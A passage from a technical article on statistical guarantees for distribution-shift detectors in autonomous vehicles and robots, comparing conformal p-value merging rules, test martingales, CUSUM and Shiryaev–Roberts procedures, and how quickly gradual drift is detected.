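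With the stricter threshold of 0.0026, one such frame isn't enough to trigger the alarm. Even two would lower the harmonic mean only to 0.0030 if the other four had p-values of 1. But this protection depends on the calibration set being small. With 10,000 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so one frame could again trigger the alarm.

The settings for the racing car behave differently. Its detector had 4,000 calibration scans, so no p-value could be below 1/4,001. With a window of 10 and ε = 0.001, about three extreme scans are enough to cause an alarm if the others are ordinary. With a window of 20 and ε = 0.0005, it takes ten or eleven. This probably helps explain why the second setting raised far fewer unnecessary alarms but missed more crashes.

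### Multiplying the evidence

Cai and Koutsoukos combine N p-values into a martingale value:

M = ∫₀¹ (a p₁^(a−1)) × (a p₂^(a−1)) × … × (a p_N^(a−1)) da

Small p-values make the factors large. The integral averages over the exponent a, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. For the example window, M is about 23.

If a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, its factor has a mean of 1 for every a. If the p-values are also independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so M has a mean of 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of 1 reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε. An alarm at M ≥ 100 would then have a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

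Neither of Cai and Koutsoukos's two detectors meets the conditions for this bound. The autoencoder detector computes its N p-values from N reconstructions of the same image. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that these reconstructions are exchangeable and that the p-values are therefore independent and uniform. However, exchangeable values can be strongly dependent. If the image contains a road sign that the network can't reconstruct, all N reconstructions have a large error. In the extreme case where ten reconstructions share the same p-value, M reaches 100 whenever that p-value is below about 0.083, so the false-alarm rate is about 8% instead of 1%.

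The deep SVDD detector uses the last N frames instead. Cai and Koutsoukos state that the resulting p-values "are not guaranteed to be independent and uniformly distributed". They suggest that the frames in a short window are roughly exchangeable if the camera records much faster than the scene changes, because the frames then differ mainly by random noise. But such frames all show nearly the same scene, which makes the p-values more dependent.

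One of the actual settings uses ten frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of M exceeds 14. The false-alarm rate would be less than one in a million per window if the p-values were independent and uniform, but about 2% if the ten frames were identical. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how often false alarms occur.

The published counts also fit poorly with independent p-values. With 20 frames and a threshold of 16, the detector raised one false alarm in the 108 ordinary runs, which contain roughly 15,000 windows. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the probability of any false alarm in those windows would be at most 0.2%.

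Besides dependence, a p-value of 0 could have caused that alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the "+1", so an extreme frame can have a p-value of 0, which makes M infinite. A program has to replace the zero with some positive number, and the result then depends on that number. With the "+1" and 2,040 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2,041. If one frame in a window of ten has that p-value and the other nine have 0.5, M is only about 0.85, so one extreme frame has almost no effect. In this respect, the corrected martingale value is more robust than the harmonic mean.

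### Adding CUSUM

The autoencoder detector bases its alarm on the CUSUM total, not directly on M. This total changes by ln M − δ at each frame. Cai and Koutsoukos found δ and the alarm threshold τ by search, and no formula connects these values to a false-alarm probability.

In one of their settings, δ is 6 and τ is 156. Suppose a road sign is in view for one second, or 20 frames, and ln M is 14 on each frame. Each frame adds 8 to the sum, which reaches 160 and causes a false alarm. If the sign is in view for only half a second, the sum reaches 80 and then falls. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how long harmless oddities last. The calibration scores can't show how long they last, because they don't record the order of the frames.

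A longer drive also gives the sum more chances to cross the threshold, so even a correct probability for a seven-second run wouldn't apply to it. A bound for a whole deployment requires a test martingale whose p-values are valid given everything that came before, and CUSUM doesn't turn dependent p-values into valid ones.

### Merging rules that remain valid

Several simple rules for combining p-values keep the bound valid under any dependence between frames. The best known is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of frames. Vovk and Wang describe a generalisation by Rüger, which multiplies the k-th smallest of n p-values by n/k, with k chosen in advance.

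With k = 3 and n = 6, Rüger's rule raises an alarm at ε = 0.01 when at least three of the six frames have p-values of 0.005 or less. Without a shift, the expected number of such frames in a window is at most 6 × 0.005 = 0.03. If three or more occurred with a probability above 0.01, the expected number would exceed 0.03. The false alarm probability is therefore at most 0.01, even if the frames are dependent, because the argument uses only expected values.

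Vovk and Wang also give a factor of 2 for the ordinary average and about 2.71 for the geometric mean. The table applies each rule to three windows: the example window, a window with one p-value of 1/1,001 and five of 0.5, and a window with all six at 0.005. At ε = 0.01, a result of 0.01 or less raises an alarm.

| Rule | Allowed dependence | Example window | One extreme frame | All six at 0.005 |
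|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | none | 0.0014 | 0.054 | 0.000000005 |
| Simes | none, or certain positive forms | 0.075 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Bonferroni | any | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 3.84 × harmonic mean | any | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| 2 × third-smallest | any | 0.08 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2.71 × geometric mean | any | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.014 |
| 2 × average | any | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

Dropping the independence assumption greatly reduces power when the evidence is moderate. Fisher's method easily flags the example window, but none of the rules that allow any dependence would flag it, even at ε = 0.05.

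The best choice among those rules depends on the shift. Bonferroni suits a fault that affects a single frame, but it also raises an alarm for any harmless oddity that scores high enough. For fog or rain, which affect every frame, doubling the third-smallest p-value or the average works better. However, one ordinary-looking frame can raise the average enough to prevent an alarm. If five p-values are 0.001 and the sixth is 0.5, twice the average is 0.17, while twice the third-smallest is 0.002.

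Chen and colleagues recommend Simes's method and the Cauchy combination over the harmonic mean because both are valid under various forms of dependence and perform about as well. In simulations for the reply to Goeman and colleagues, Wilson found that Simes and Bonferroni both remained valid under the dependence that had invalidated the harmonic mean. Bates and colleagues prove that when the test inputs are independent, conformal p-values have a kind of positive dependence under which Simes is valid. The scores of consecutive frames are probably positively related too, but the proof doesn't cover them. Making Simes valid under any dependence requires multiplying its result by another factor, which is 2.45 for six frames and raises the example window's value from 0.075 to 0.18.

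An engineer can also avoid merging p-values by computing one score per window, such as the average distance to the nearest memory over the window's six frames. The bound then holds at ε without an extra factor, as it does with one score per run, but the windows have to be exchangeable. If that means taking only one window from each run, a threshold of 1% again requires 99 calibration runs, about five times as many as Yang and colleagues had.

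## How can one bound cover a whole deployment?

At 20 frames a second, a detector with a sliding window tests 72,000 windows an hour, so a bound of 1% per window allows an expected 720 false alarms an hour. Similarity between neighbouring windows makes the alarms cluster but doesn't change this number, because expected values add even when the windows are dependent.

A per-run bound has the same problem on a longer timescale. If a car makes 10,000 half-hour drives in its lifetime, a bound of 1% per drive allows up to 100 false alarms on average.

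Lowering ε isn't practical. Those drives contain 360 million windows, so limiting the probability of any false alarm to 1% in this way would require an ε of 0.01/360,000,000. A conformal p-value can be that small only with at least about 36 billion calibration scores, the equivalent of 57 years of video. The designer would also have to know the car's lifetime in advance.

Sequential tests accumulate evidence across readings instead of evaluating each window separately. Their bounds hold for as long as the detector runs.

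### Ever, or on average

Some sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Others guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm when there is no shift. At 20 frames a second, an average run length of 72 million frames is 1,000 hours.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no detector can have both a finite average run length and a probability below 1 of ever raising a false alarm, because any chance of never raising one makes the average infinite. They recommend bounding the probability when false alarms would have unacceptable consequences, and bounding the average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable.

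A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on the first frame with probability ½ and otherwise waits for 144 million frames. Its average run length is 72 million frames, but half of all cars have a false alarm immediately. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also prove that, for their own detectors with a guaranteed average of γ frames, the probability of a false alarm in the first m frames is at most m/γ. For an average of 1,000 hours, the probability of a false alarm in the first hour is at most 0.1%.

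Even a well-behaved detector's time to its first false alarm varies widely. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 streams without a shift, using a detector guaranteed to average at least one million readings before a false alarm. The mean was 1.125 million readings, but the median was 0.78 million, and a quarter of the streams had a false alarm within 320,000. For a camera taking 20 readings per second, these are 15.6, 10.8 and 4.4 hours.

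The difference between the two bounds is large for a fleet. If 10,000 cars each have a 1% probability of ever raising a false alarm, the expected number of affected cars is at most 100 over the fleet's whole lifetime. If each car instead has an average run length of 1,000 hours and restarts its detector after every alarm, the fleet can have about ten false alarms per hour when all the cars are on the road.

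### A series of fair bets

A test martingale is a running measure of the evidence for a shift. It starts at 1, never goes negative and does not grow on average when there is no shift. It can be built as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each frame that its p-value will be low.

Each bet multiplies the wealth by a factor that depends on the p-value. For example, the factor 2(1 − p) almost doubles the wealth after a very strange frame and removes most of it after a very ordinary one. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, this factor has a mean of 1, so the bet is fair. The same is true of any other non-negative function of p with a mean of 1.

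The table follows the gambler through the six p-values used earlier to compare merging rules.

| Frame | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 7.22 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 22.2 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 22.2 |

Ville's inequality turns this wealth into a bound for the whole deployment. If there is no shift, then

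probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100. Fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above its initial value of 1, whatever the stopping rule. If the gambler reached 100 with a probability above 1%, the expected wealth would be above 1. A detector that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the deployment lasts. In the example, the wealth passes 20 at the fifth frame, which is enough for an alarm at α = 5% but not at 1%.

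A single odd frame can't trigger the alarm with this bet, because no factor exceeds 2. Reaching 100 takes at least seven frames, or 0.35 seconds. Other fair bets assign a larger factor to a single extreme p-value and lack this protection.

The gambler may change the bet at any time based on earlier p-values, which is useful because the designer doesn't know what a shift will look like. Vovk and colleagues use the factor 1 + λ(p − ½) and divide the initial money equally among three strategies: betting on low p-values (λ = −1), betting on high ones (λ = 1) and not betting (λ = 0). At each step they pool 1% of the money and redistribute it equally. The combined wealth is still a test martingale, since moving money between fair bets keeps them fair. A bet on high p-values can detect shifts that lower the score, as fog did with the β-VAE.

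Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, which is a stronger condition than the single-frame bound requires. P-values that are each uniform but depend on one another may not meet this condition, because the gambler could use the earlier ones to predict the next.

### Fresh money for every frame

When there is no shift, the expected wealth stays at 1 but the typical wealth shrinks, because a few very lucky gamblers account for the average. With the factor 2(1 − p), the typical wealth falls below a trillionth within 100 ordinary frames. Vovk and colleagues bet more cautiously, but in their simulations the median wealth after a million ordinary readings was still 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. The gambler has to win back such losses before raising an alarm, which delays detection.

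The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure gives the gambler 1 new unit of money before every frame. The total wealth R then follows a simple rule:

new R = (old R + 1) × factor

The detector raises an alarm when R reaches γ. Without a shift, each unit keeps its expected value of 1, so the expected value of R after t frames is t. Since R is at least γ at the alarm, the average run length, which is the expected number of frames until then, is also at least γ. In the example, R is 45 after six frames, compared with 22 for the single gambler, but the threshold that guarantees an average of at least 1,000 hours before a false alarm is 72 million.

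The CUSUM procedure uses only the starting point with the largest value instead of summing over all of them. Its value can't exceed R, so it takes at least as long to reach γ, and the same bound applies. Both are e-detectors, which are non-negative quantities whose expected value, no matter when monitoring stops, is at most the expected number of readings so far.

The CUSUM detector by Cai and Koutsoukos doesn't have this guarantee because its p-values depend on one another. If its martingale value were a fair bet given all earlier frames, the threshold of 156 would guarantee an average run length of at least e¹⁵⁶ frames, which is more than 10⁶⁷.

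A gambler can also restart without receiving new money, by dividing the original unit among all possible starting times. The total is still a test martingale, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas express both options in one formula, which assigns a weight to each starting time. The detector has a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm if the weights add up to at most 1, and a bound on the average run length if each weight is at most 1.

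Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the unit of money so gradually that the share still in reserve after t frames is ln 2 / ln(t + 2). After 1,000 hours of video, 3.8% remains for bets that start later.

### A growing reference set

The bets are fair only if each p-value is uniform given the earlier ones, and this depends on which scores the detector compares each new reading's score with. The classical method adds every new reading to the reference set, so it ranks each one among all readings so far.

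Ranking each reading's score among the scores so far makes the ranks independent when there is no shift. For example, if three readings have different scores, the first can only have rank 1, the second can have 2 ranks, and the third can have 3. That gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 possible sequences of ranks, one for each order of the scores. Exchangeability makes all 6 orders equally likely, so all 6 sequences of ranks are equally likely too, and knowing the earlier ranks doesn't help to predict the next. The same argument works for any number of readings. Adding a random number to break ties and fill the gaps between ranks makes the p-values exactly uniform and independent.

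The drawback is that shifted readings also enter the reference set. Suppose a detector starts with 1,000 ordinary scores, and every shifted reading scores higher than all of them. The first shifted reading has a p-value of at most 0.001. After 1,000 shifted frames, or 50 seconds, half the reference set is shifted, and new p-values are spread evenly between 0 and about 0.5. After 9,000 shifted frames, the range is 0 to about 0.9. The gambler with the factor 2(1 − p) then tends to lose money, even though every new frame is shifted. A shift this extreme would trigger an alarm long before that, but a milder one may not.

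Vovk and colleagues saw this effect when a model trained on white wines began to receive red ones. With one choice of score, the wealth grew at first and then stopped, as if the red wines had become "a new normal". Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this effect test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their simulation, the average p-value moved sharply away from 0.5 after the shift and then gradually drifted back.

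### A fixed reference set

Comparing every reading with the same calibration set avoids contamination, and most published detectors for cars and robots already do this. But it also makes the p-values dependent. If the calibration set contains too few high scores, ordinary frames will look slightly strange for as long as the detector uses it. A gambler who notices this can keep winning even when there is no shift. Shaer and colleagues found that naively betting with a fixed set pushed the false-alarm rate above its nominal level, especially when the set was small.

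Measurements can easily miss this problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that reuses 500 calibration scores. The paper does not prove that the bets stay fair, and it only measures false-alarm rates over limited periods. One of its evaluations draws the streams without a shift from the same 500 scores. The calibration set then matches the test stream perfectly, which removes the error that makes the bets unfair. Streams of new ordinary readings would be a better check.

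The dependence between the ranks has a simple exact form, which Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derived. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots, one below the lowest score, one above the highest and one between each pair of neighbours. The law gives the probability that the next reading lands in slot j, given the slots of all earlier readings:

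1. Before reading t arrives, the detector has seen n calibration scores and t − 1 new ones. Together, these n + t − 1 scores leave n + t gaps on the line.
2. If there is no shift, the next reading is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, whatever the order in which the earlier scores arrived.
3. If slot j already contains N readings, they divide it into N + 1 gaps.

So

probability of slot j = (1 + earlier visits to j) / (n + t)

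Kuang and Xia prove this for independent readings in a different way, using the random lengths of the slots. The law is the same as for a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour.

Three calibration scores create four slots where a new reading can land. The first reading lands in the top slot with probability 1/4. If it does, the second lands there with probability 2/5, so both land there with probability 1/10. If the readings were independent, that probability would be 1/16. With 1,000 calibration scores, six successive readings in the top slot are about 700 times as likely as under independence, though extremely rare in either case.

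The example also shows how naive betting violates Ville's inequality. If a gambler assumes independence and bets everything on the top slot each time, each win multiplies the money by 4. Two wins give a wealth of 16. Ville's inequality would limit the probability of this to 1/16, but the actual probability is 1/10.

### Betting against the exact law

Kuang and Xia's predictive rank martingale corrects the odds. After one visit to the top slot, the probability of another is 2/5, so a winning bet on it should multiply the money by 5/2 instead of 4. Two wins then multiply the money by 4 × 5/2 = 10, with probability 1/10, and the expected wealth is 1 again.

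In general, the gambler divides the money over all the slots before each reading. If a share q goes to the slot where the reading lands, and the law gave that slot probability π, the wealth is multiplied by q/π. The expected factor is the sum of π × q/π over all slots, which is always 1. The wealth is therefore a test martingale, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for any calibration set size and any length of deployment.

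A detector with 1,000 calibration scores has too many slots to bet on each one separately. Kuang and Xia therefore bet on a feature of the reading's position u, the share of calibration scores at or below it. Their "order" feature is u − ½, which is positive for strange readings and negative for ordinary ones. The factor is

1 + λ × (feature − its expected value under the law)

where λ lies between −1 and 1 and adapts to earlier readings. With three calibration scores, the order feature is ½ in the top slot. Its expected value is 0 for the first reading, but 0.1 for the second if the first landed in the top slot. The most aggressive bet then pays 1.4 instead of 1.5 for a second visit. The gambler earns less from a pattern that a peculiarity of the calibration set could explain.

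Another feature, |2u − 1| − ½, responds when readings become more extreme in both directions. The designer can split the initial money among several features, as Vovk and colleagues do. The designer must choose the features before looking at the calibration data, but the bound still holds if a bad choice reduces power.

Kuang and Xia ran simulations without a shift, using between 10 and 5,000 calibration scores and monitoring 20,000 readings in each of 10,000 repetitions. The measured false-alarm rates stayed below the nominal 5%. A camera can produce 20,000 readings in 17 minutes, so the simulations are too short to establish the guarantee for a whole deployment, which comes from the proof.

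### Charging each bet for calibration error

Shaer and colleagues correct the fixed-set test differently, using a conditional conformal test martingale that accounts for the largest error the calibration set is likely to contain.

If the detector knew the true distribution of ordinary scores, it could replace u by the true probability of a score at or below the new one. This probability averages exactly ½ without a shift. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far u can be from it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the difference is at most

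w = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

for every possible score at once. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, w is 0.039. The factor for each bet, apart from a scaling constant that keeps it non-negative, is

1 + λ(u − ½) − |λ|w

Without a shift, the average of u is within w of ½, so the middle term can add at most |λ|w on average. The last term, which Liu and colleagues compare to a tax, subtracts that amount from every bet regardless of the outcome, so the bets can't be profitable on average. The wealth grows systematically only if the average of u moves more than w away from ½. With 100 calibration scores, w is 0.12, so small calibration sets make the test insensitive.

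Its guarantee has two layers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set is good, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm with it is then at most α. With a bad calibration set, there is no limit. Kuang and Xia and Liu and colleagues both derive the total:

probability of any false alarm ≤ α(1 − δ) + δ = α + (1 − α)δ

Shaer and colleagues used α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 in their simulations, so the proven total is 14.5%. Lowering α alone can't bring it down to 5%, because δ is already 10%. Choosing δ = 0.01 and α = 0.04 gives a total just under 5%, but it raises w from 0.039 to 0.051 for 1,000 scores, so a shift must be slightly larger for the test to detect it.

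The 14.5% is an upper limit, and the measured rates in simulations with normally distributed scores were below 5%. Kuang and Xia found settings in which the rate exceeds α, but their continuous example is extreme. It uses five calibration scores and δ = 0.9, and the rate is at least 1.2% for an α of 1%.

Tied scores are a more practical danger. Kuang and Xia tested streams of zeros and ones with equal probability, and the conditional martingale raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. In such a stream, u is about ½ for a zero and 1 for a one, so it averages ¾ even without a shift, which is far outside the allowance of 0.039. The predictive rank martingale breaks ties at random, and its false-alarm rate was 3.4%. A detector whose score takes only a few distinct values therefore needs random tie-breaking.

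The predictive rank martingale has the lower total bound, but its α is an average over calibration sets. If every car has the same set, an α of 5% could mean that 19 out of 20 possible sets never cause a false alarm and the other one causes a false alarm in every car. The conditional martingale's bound applies to the set actually in use. The manufacturer can have 90% confidence that each car has at most a 5% probability of ever raising a false alarm. The conditional martingale can't guarantee this with certainty, and Kuang and Xia prove that no test with useful power can do so for every distribution of scores.

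### Learning the direction of the shift

These tests all reduce each reading to one score that the designer fixes in advance. If the score doesn't react to a shift, no betting strategy can detect it. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the detector learn a new score while it runs. At each step, it estimates when a shift might have begun and trains a classifier to distinguish the readings before and after that time. It then bets that the next reading will resemble the later group.

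For the bet to be fair, the detector has to subtract the score's expected value for ordinary readings. It doesn't know this value, so it uses the average over a calibration set of m readings:

return = score of the new reading − average score of the calibration readings

Zhou and colleagues put this return into the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, with the factor 1 + λ × return. They call the result an asymptotic e-detector because its bound on the average run length holds only in the limit as m grows. The classifier must not use the calibration data, because the average would then no longer be a neutral estimate. The theorem also limits how complex the classifiers can be.

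In their experiments with restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes written by AI, 30 calibration readings were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. That may not hold for the run lengths a car needs, because the theorem gives no minimum m for a given target. Suppose the classifier settles on one score, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 30 calibration readings could easily be 0.05 too low. At λ = 0.5, the wealth would then grow by about 1.3% per frame even without a shift, and reach the threshold for 1,000 hours in little more than a minute. Other calibration sets could give runs long enough to keep the average above its target, even though a car with this set would have a false alarm almost at once.

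The table compares the guarantees.

| Test | Reference set | Guarantee when there is no shift |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale on conformal p-values | growing | at most α probability of any false alarm |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts on the same p-values | growing | average run length of at least γ |
| Predictive rank martingale | fixed | at most α probability of any false alarm, averaged over calibration sets |
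| Conditional conformal martingale | fixed | at most α for a good calibration set, α + (1 − α)δ in total |
| Asymptotic e-detector | fixed | average run length of at least 1/α in the limit of a large calibration set |

### The assumption of independent readings

All these guarantees assume that ordinary readings are independent, or at least exchangeable, but raw sensor streams are neither. Suppose a road sign gives every frame a p-value of 0.02 while it is in view. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and multiplies the stake by 2(1 − p) at each frame has 1.96⁷ = 111 units after seven frames, so the sign causes a false alarm at α = 1% in about a third of a second. The exact law for a fixed calibration set doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for the shared calibration scores but not for the similarity of successive frames.

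Such an alarm is technically correct, because the null hypothesis is that the readings are independent draws from one distribution, and for video this is false even on an uneventful drive. Shaer and colleagues ran their test on a series in which each value is 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The series behaves the same way throughout and has the same average as the reference data, although it varies more. Their test detected it faster than the alternatives they tried. An adaptive gambler can profit from such a series because high values tend to follow high values.

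Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new readings in randomly shuffled batches, so that their order doesn't trigger an alarm. This isn't enough for video, since all the frames in a short batch may show the same road sign. Thinning the stream to one frame every few minutes may help more, but the gambler's capital can at most double with each frame, so it would need at least seven frames to reach 100.

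Using one score per drive is again the sounder option, provided that the drives are exchangeable. Betting on successive drives also helps when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration runs, no single drive can justify an alarm at the 1% level, but the probability that two successive drives both score above all 20 runs is 1/21 × 2/22, or 0.43%.

A gambler who bets half the money on the top slot and keeps the rest would multiply the total by 11 after the first strange drive, 6 after the second and 4.3 after the third. The total is then 286, enough for an alarm at α = 1%. Each drive that lands in any other slot halves the total, so a gambler who starts long before the shift also needs to hold some money in reserve. The bound covers every drive the car makes, but the alarm comes only at the end of the third strange drive.

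## How soon is a gradual shift detected?

How much a betting test gains from new readings depends on how much they differ from the calibration data. When a lens slowly collects dirt, the first affected frames look almost the same as ordinary ones, so the test gains very little from them.

### Why small shifts take so long

Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift moves the mean to μ. Rank-based tests profit when u, the share of calibration scores at or below the new one, no longer averages ½. With a large calibration set, this rank signal is

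average of u − ½ = Φ(μ/√2) − ½

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. Φ(μ/√2) is also the probability that a shifted reading scores higher than an ordinary one. At μ = 1 this probability is 76%, so the signal is 0.26. At μ = 0.1 it is just under 53%, and the signal is 0.028.

The best stake is roughly proportional to the signal, and the average gain per reading is the stake times the signal, so the gain is roughly proportional to the signal's square. Kuang and Xia prove that the detection delay of their predictive rank martingale scales inversely with this square, apart from a logarithmic factor. A shift of μ = 0.1 therefore needs about 85 times as many readings as a shift of μ = 1. In their simulations with 1,000 calibration scores, the test detected a sudden shift of μ = 1 within 24 readings in 80% of runs. By the same scaling, a shift of μ = 0.1 would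 take about 2,000 readings.

Even that is optimistic, because the signal weakens as the test runs. The predictive rank martingale adjusts for peculiarities of its calibration set, and a small persistent shift looks much like one. With n calibration scores, the average payoff after t readings is (n + 1)/(n + t) times its initial value. With 1,000 scores, it falls to about a third of that value after 2,000 readings.

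A shift can also be hard to detect because it doesn't move the mean. If a camera's noise slowly increases, scores may spread out in both directions while u still averages ½. For normal scores, the dispersion feature, |2u − 1| − ½, has a signal of 2 arctan(σ)/π − ½, where σ is the new standard deviation. A 10% increase in spread gives a signal of 0.030, about as weak as the signal from moving the mean by 0.1.

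### Steady drift

If the mean rises by r per reading, the evidence from each reading grows with the square of the distance covered so far. For small shifts, the total after t readings is proportional to

r² × (1² + 2² + … + t²) ≈ r²t³/3

Half of this total comes from the last fifth of the readings. If the test needs a fixed amount of evidence, the delay is proportional to r^(−2/3). A drift half as fast then takes about 1.6 times as long to detect, but the mean has moved only 0.8 times as far when the alarm is raised.

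Kuang and Xia's simulations roughly follow this rule. They used 1,000 calibration scores and α = 5%, started the drift at the first reading, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The table shows how many readings each test needed to catch the drift in 80% of runs. The last column shows how far the mean had moved, in standard deviations, when the predictive rank martingale reached 80%.

| Drift per reading | Predictive rank martingale | Conditional martingale | Growing reference set | Distance moved |
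|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33 | 37 | 40 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 44 | 49 | 52 | 1.32 |
| 0.015 | 68 | 77 | 76 | 1.02 |

Halving the drift from 0.03 to 0.015 multiplied the detection delay by 1.55, close to the predicted 1.59. The predictive rank martingale detected the shift 10 to 12% faster than the conditional martingale.

All of these drifts are fast compared with the drift caused by a lens getting dirty. At 20 readings per second, the slowest moves the mean by one standard deviation in 3.3 seconds. If the rule held for a drift 1,000 times slower, the detection delay would be 100 times as long, or 6,800 readings, and the mean would have moved by only 0.1 standard deviations. For shifts that small, however, the main obstacle is the size of the calibration set.

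### When the reference follows the drift

A test that compares new readings with slightly older ones can miss a slow drift completely. If the mean rises by 0.001 per reading and the test compares readings taken 100 apart, the difference in means is always 0.1, however far the system has moved from its original conditions.

A growing reference set starts with the calibration data and adds each new reading. Under a steady drift, its average lags behind the newest readings by at least half the total distance the readings have moved. This lag helps explain why the growing set did almost as well as the fixed one in the table. If the drift stops, the average gradually catches up.

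In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping some of the original data for comparison. Their test works on complete runs, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway, and uses one random image from each:

1. Set aside a random third of the original images. Split the rest into older and more recent ones.
2. Train a small neural network to tell which of two images is the more recent.
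3. After each new run, pair its image with one of the images set aside, and let the network guess which is newer.
4. Update the wealth, add the new image to the "more recent" training images, and train the network a little further.

If there is no shift, the network guesses correctly half the time, however it was trained. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so the average factor is 1. The alarm threshold of 100 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

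The published proof of this bound has a gap because it assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable and each right with probability ½. That would be true even if a single coin toss decided whether all the guesses were right or all were wrong, but the wealth would then reach 100 half the time. The bound is sound if each stored image appears in only one pair, because every guess is then a fair coin toss given the earlier ones. The paper describes drawing the images at random and doesn't mention removing them afterwards. With the 213 images in the main experiment, reuse would typically change the accuracy by about 2 percentage points, probably too little to matter. Luo and colleagues recorded two false alarms in 300 simulations without a shift, each with 200 new runs.

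### From afternoon to night

The main experiment used a flight simulator. The original images covered 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., and the new ones arrived in chronological order from 5 p.m. on. The test raised its alarm after 14.45 runs on average, at about 5:12 p.m. A separate simulation showed that a vision-based controller trained on morning images consistently failed to keep the aircraft on course after about 6:20 p.m.

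Luo and colleagues also tried two conformal martingales with growing reference sets and nearest-neighbour scores. The version that compared pixels took 161 runs on average to detect the shift and missed it in 34 of 100 trials. The version that compared features from a pretrained network took 37 runs on average and missed it once.

The recency test was nearly as fast as it could be, since the wealth takes 13 runs to reach 100 even if every guess is right. But the experiment probably made detection easier than it would be with a new kind of drift. The network had already learned to distinguish earlier from later images of the same day, so it may have been able to recognize fading light before the first evening image arrived. The stored images also covered the whole day, so an image from 5 p.m. already differed from most of them.

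A hardware experiment better shows how the test handles an unfamiliar drift. A robot floating on a granite table had to find its way to a docking target, and after each run the researchers stuck another white strip over the target. The test raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. Neither of the other tests raised an alarm before the failure. Under the payoffs above, an alarm at run 21 means 18 of the 21 guesses were right. This was one sequence of runs, so it doesn't show how much the warning time varies.

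The fixed payoffs make slower drift harder to detect, because the wealth grows in the long run only if more than 62% of guesses are right. For normal scores, even the best possible guesser reaches that accuracy only after the mean has moved by about 0.43 standard deviations. Smaller payoffs can lower the break-even accuracy. Factors of 1.10 and 0.90 lower it to 52.5%, but an alarm then takes at least 49 runs.

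The fixed payoffs also reduce wealth while there is no shift. After 100 ordinary runs, the typical wealth is about six millionths, and raising it to 100 takes 44 correct guesses in a row. After 1,000 ordinary runs, it takes 329. In both gradual-shift experiments, the shift began with the first new run, so this loss had no time to build up.

### Drift that begins late

Most shifts begin after a long ordinary period, and many adaptive tests then react slowly. In Kuang and Xia's simulations of a sudden shift of two standard deviations, the predictive rank martingale took 27 readings to reach 80% detection when the shift followed about 200 ordinary readings, and 113 when it followed about 4,000. After thousands of ordinary readings, the bet is close to zero, and it moves away slowly because the learning rule that adjusts it takes smaller steps as data accumulate.

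The restarting portfolio of Liu and colleagues solves this by starting a new learner before every reading. Each learner has three investments: cash, a bet on high scores and a bet on low scores. Both bets include the conditional martingale's charge for calibration error. Each learner is a universal portfolio, a method Thomas Cover proposed in 1991. It spreads its money over all fixed mixtures of the three investments and lets each share grow or shrink, so the successful mixtures soon hold most of the money.

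A learner's wealth stays constant until its start time, so the learner that starts when the shift begins has lost nothing and isn't slowed down by data from before the shift. The user chooses only α and the confidence level for the calibration set, not a learning rate or a waiting period.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the same three drift rates, with 2,000 calibration scores and α = 5%. They ran 100 simulations for each rate and starting time. The table gives the median number of readings from the start of the drift to the alarm.

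| Drift per reading | Ordinary readings first | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| 0.015 | 600 | 81 | 98 | 104 |
| 0.015 | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.03 | 4,000 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
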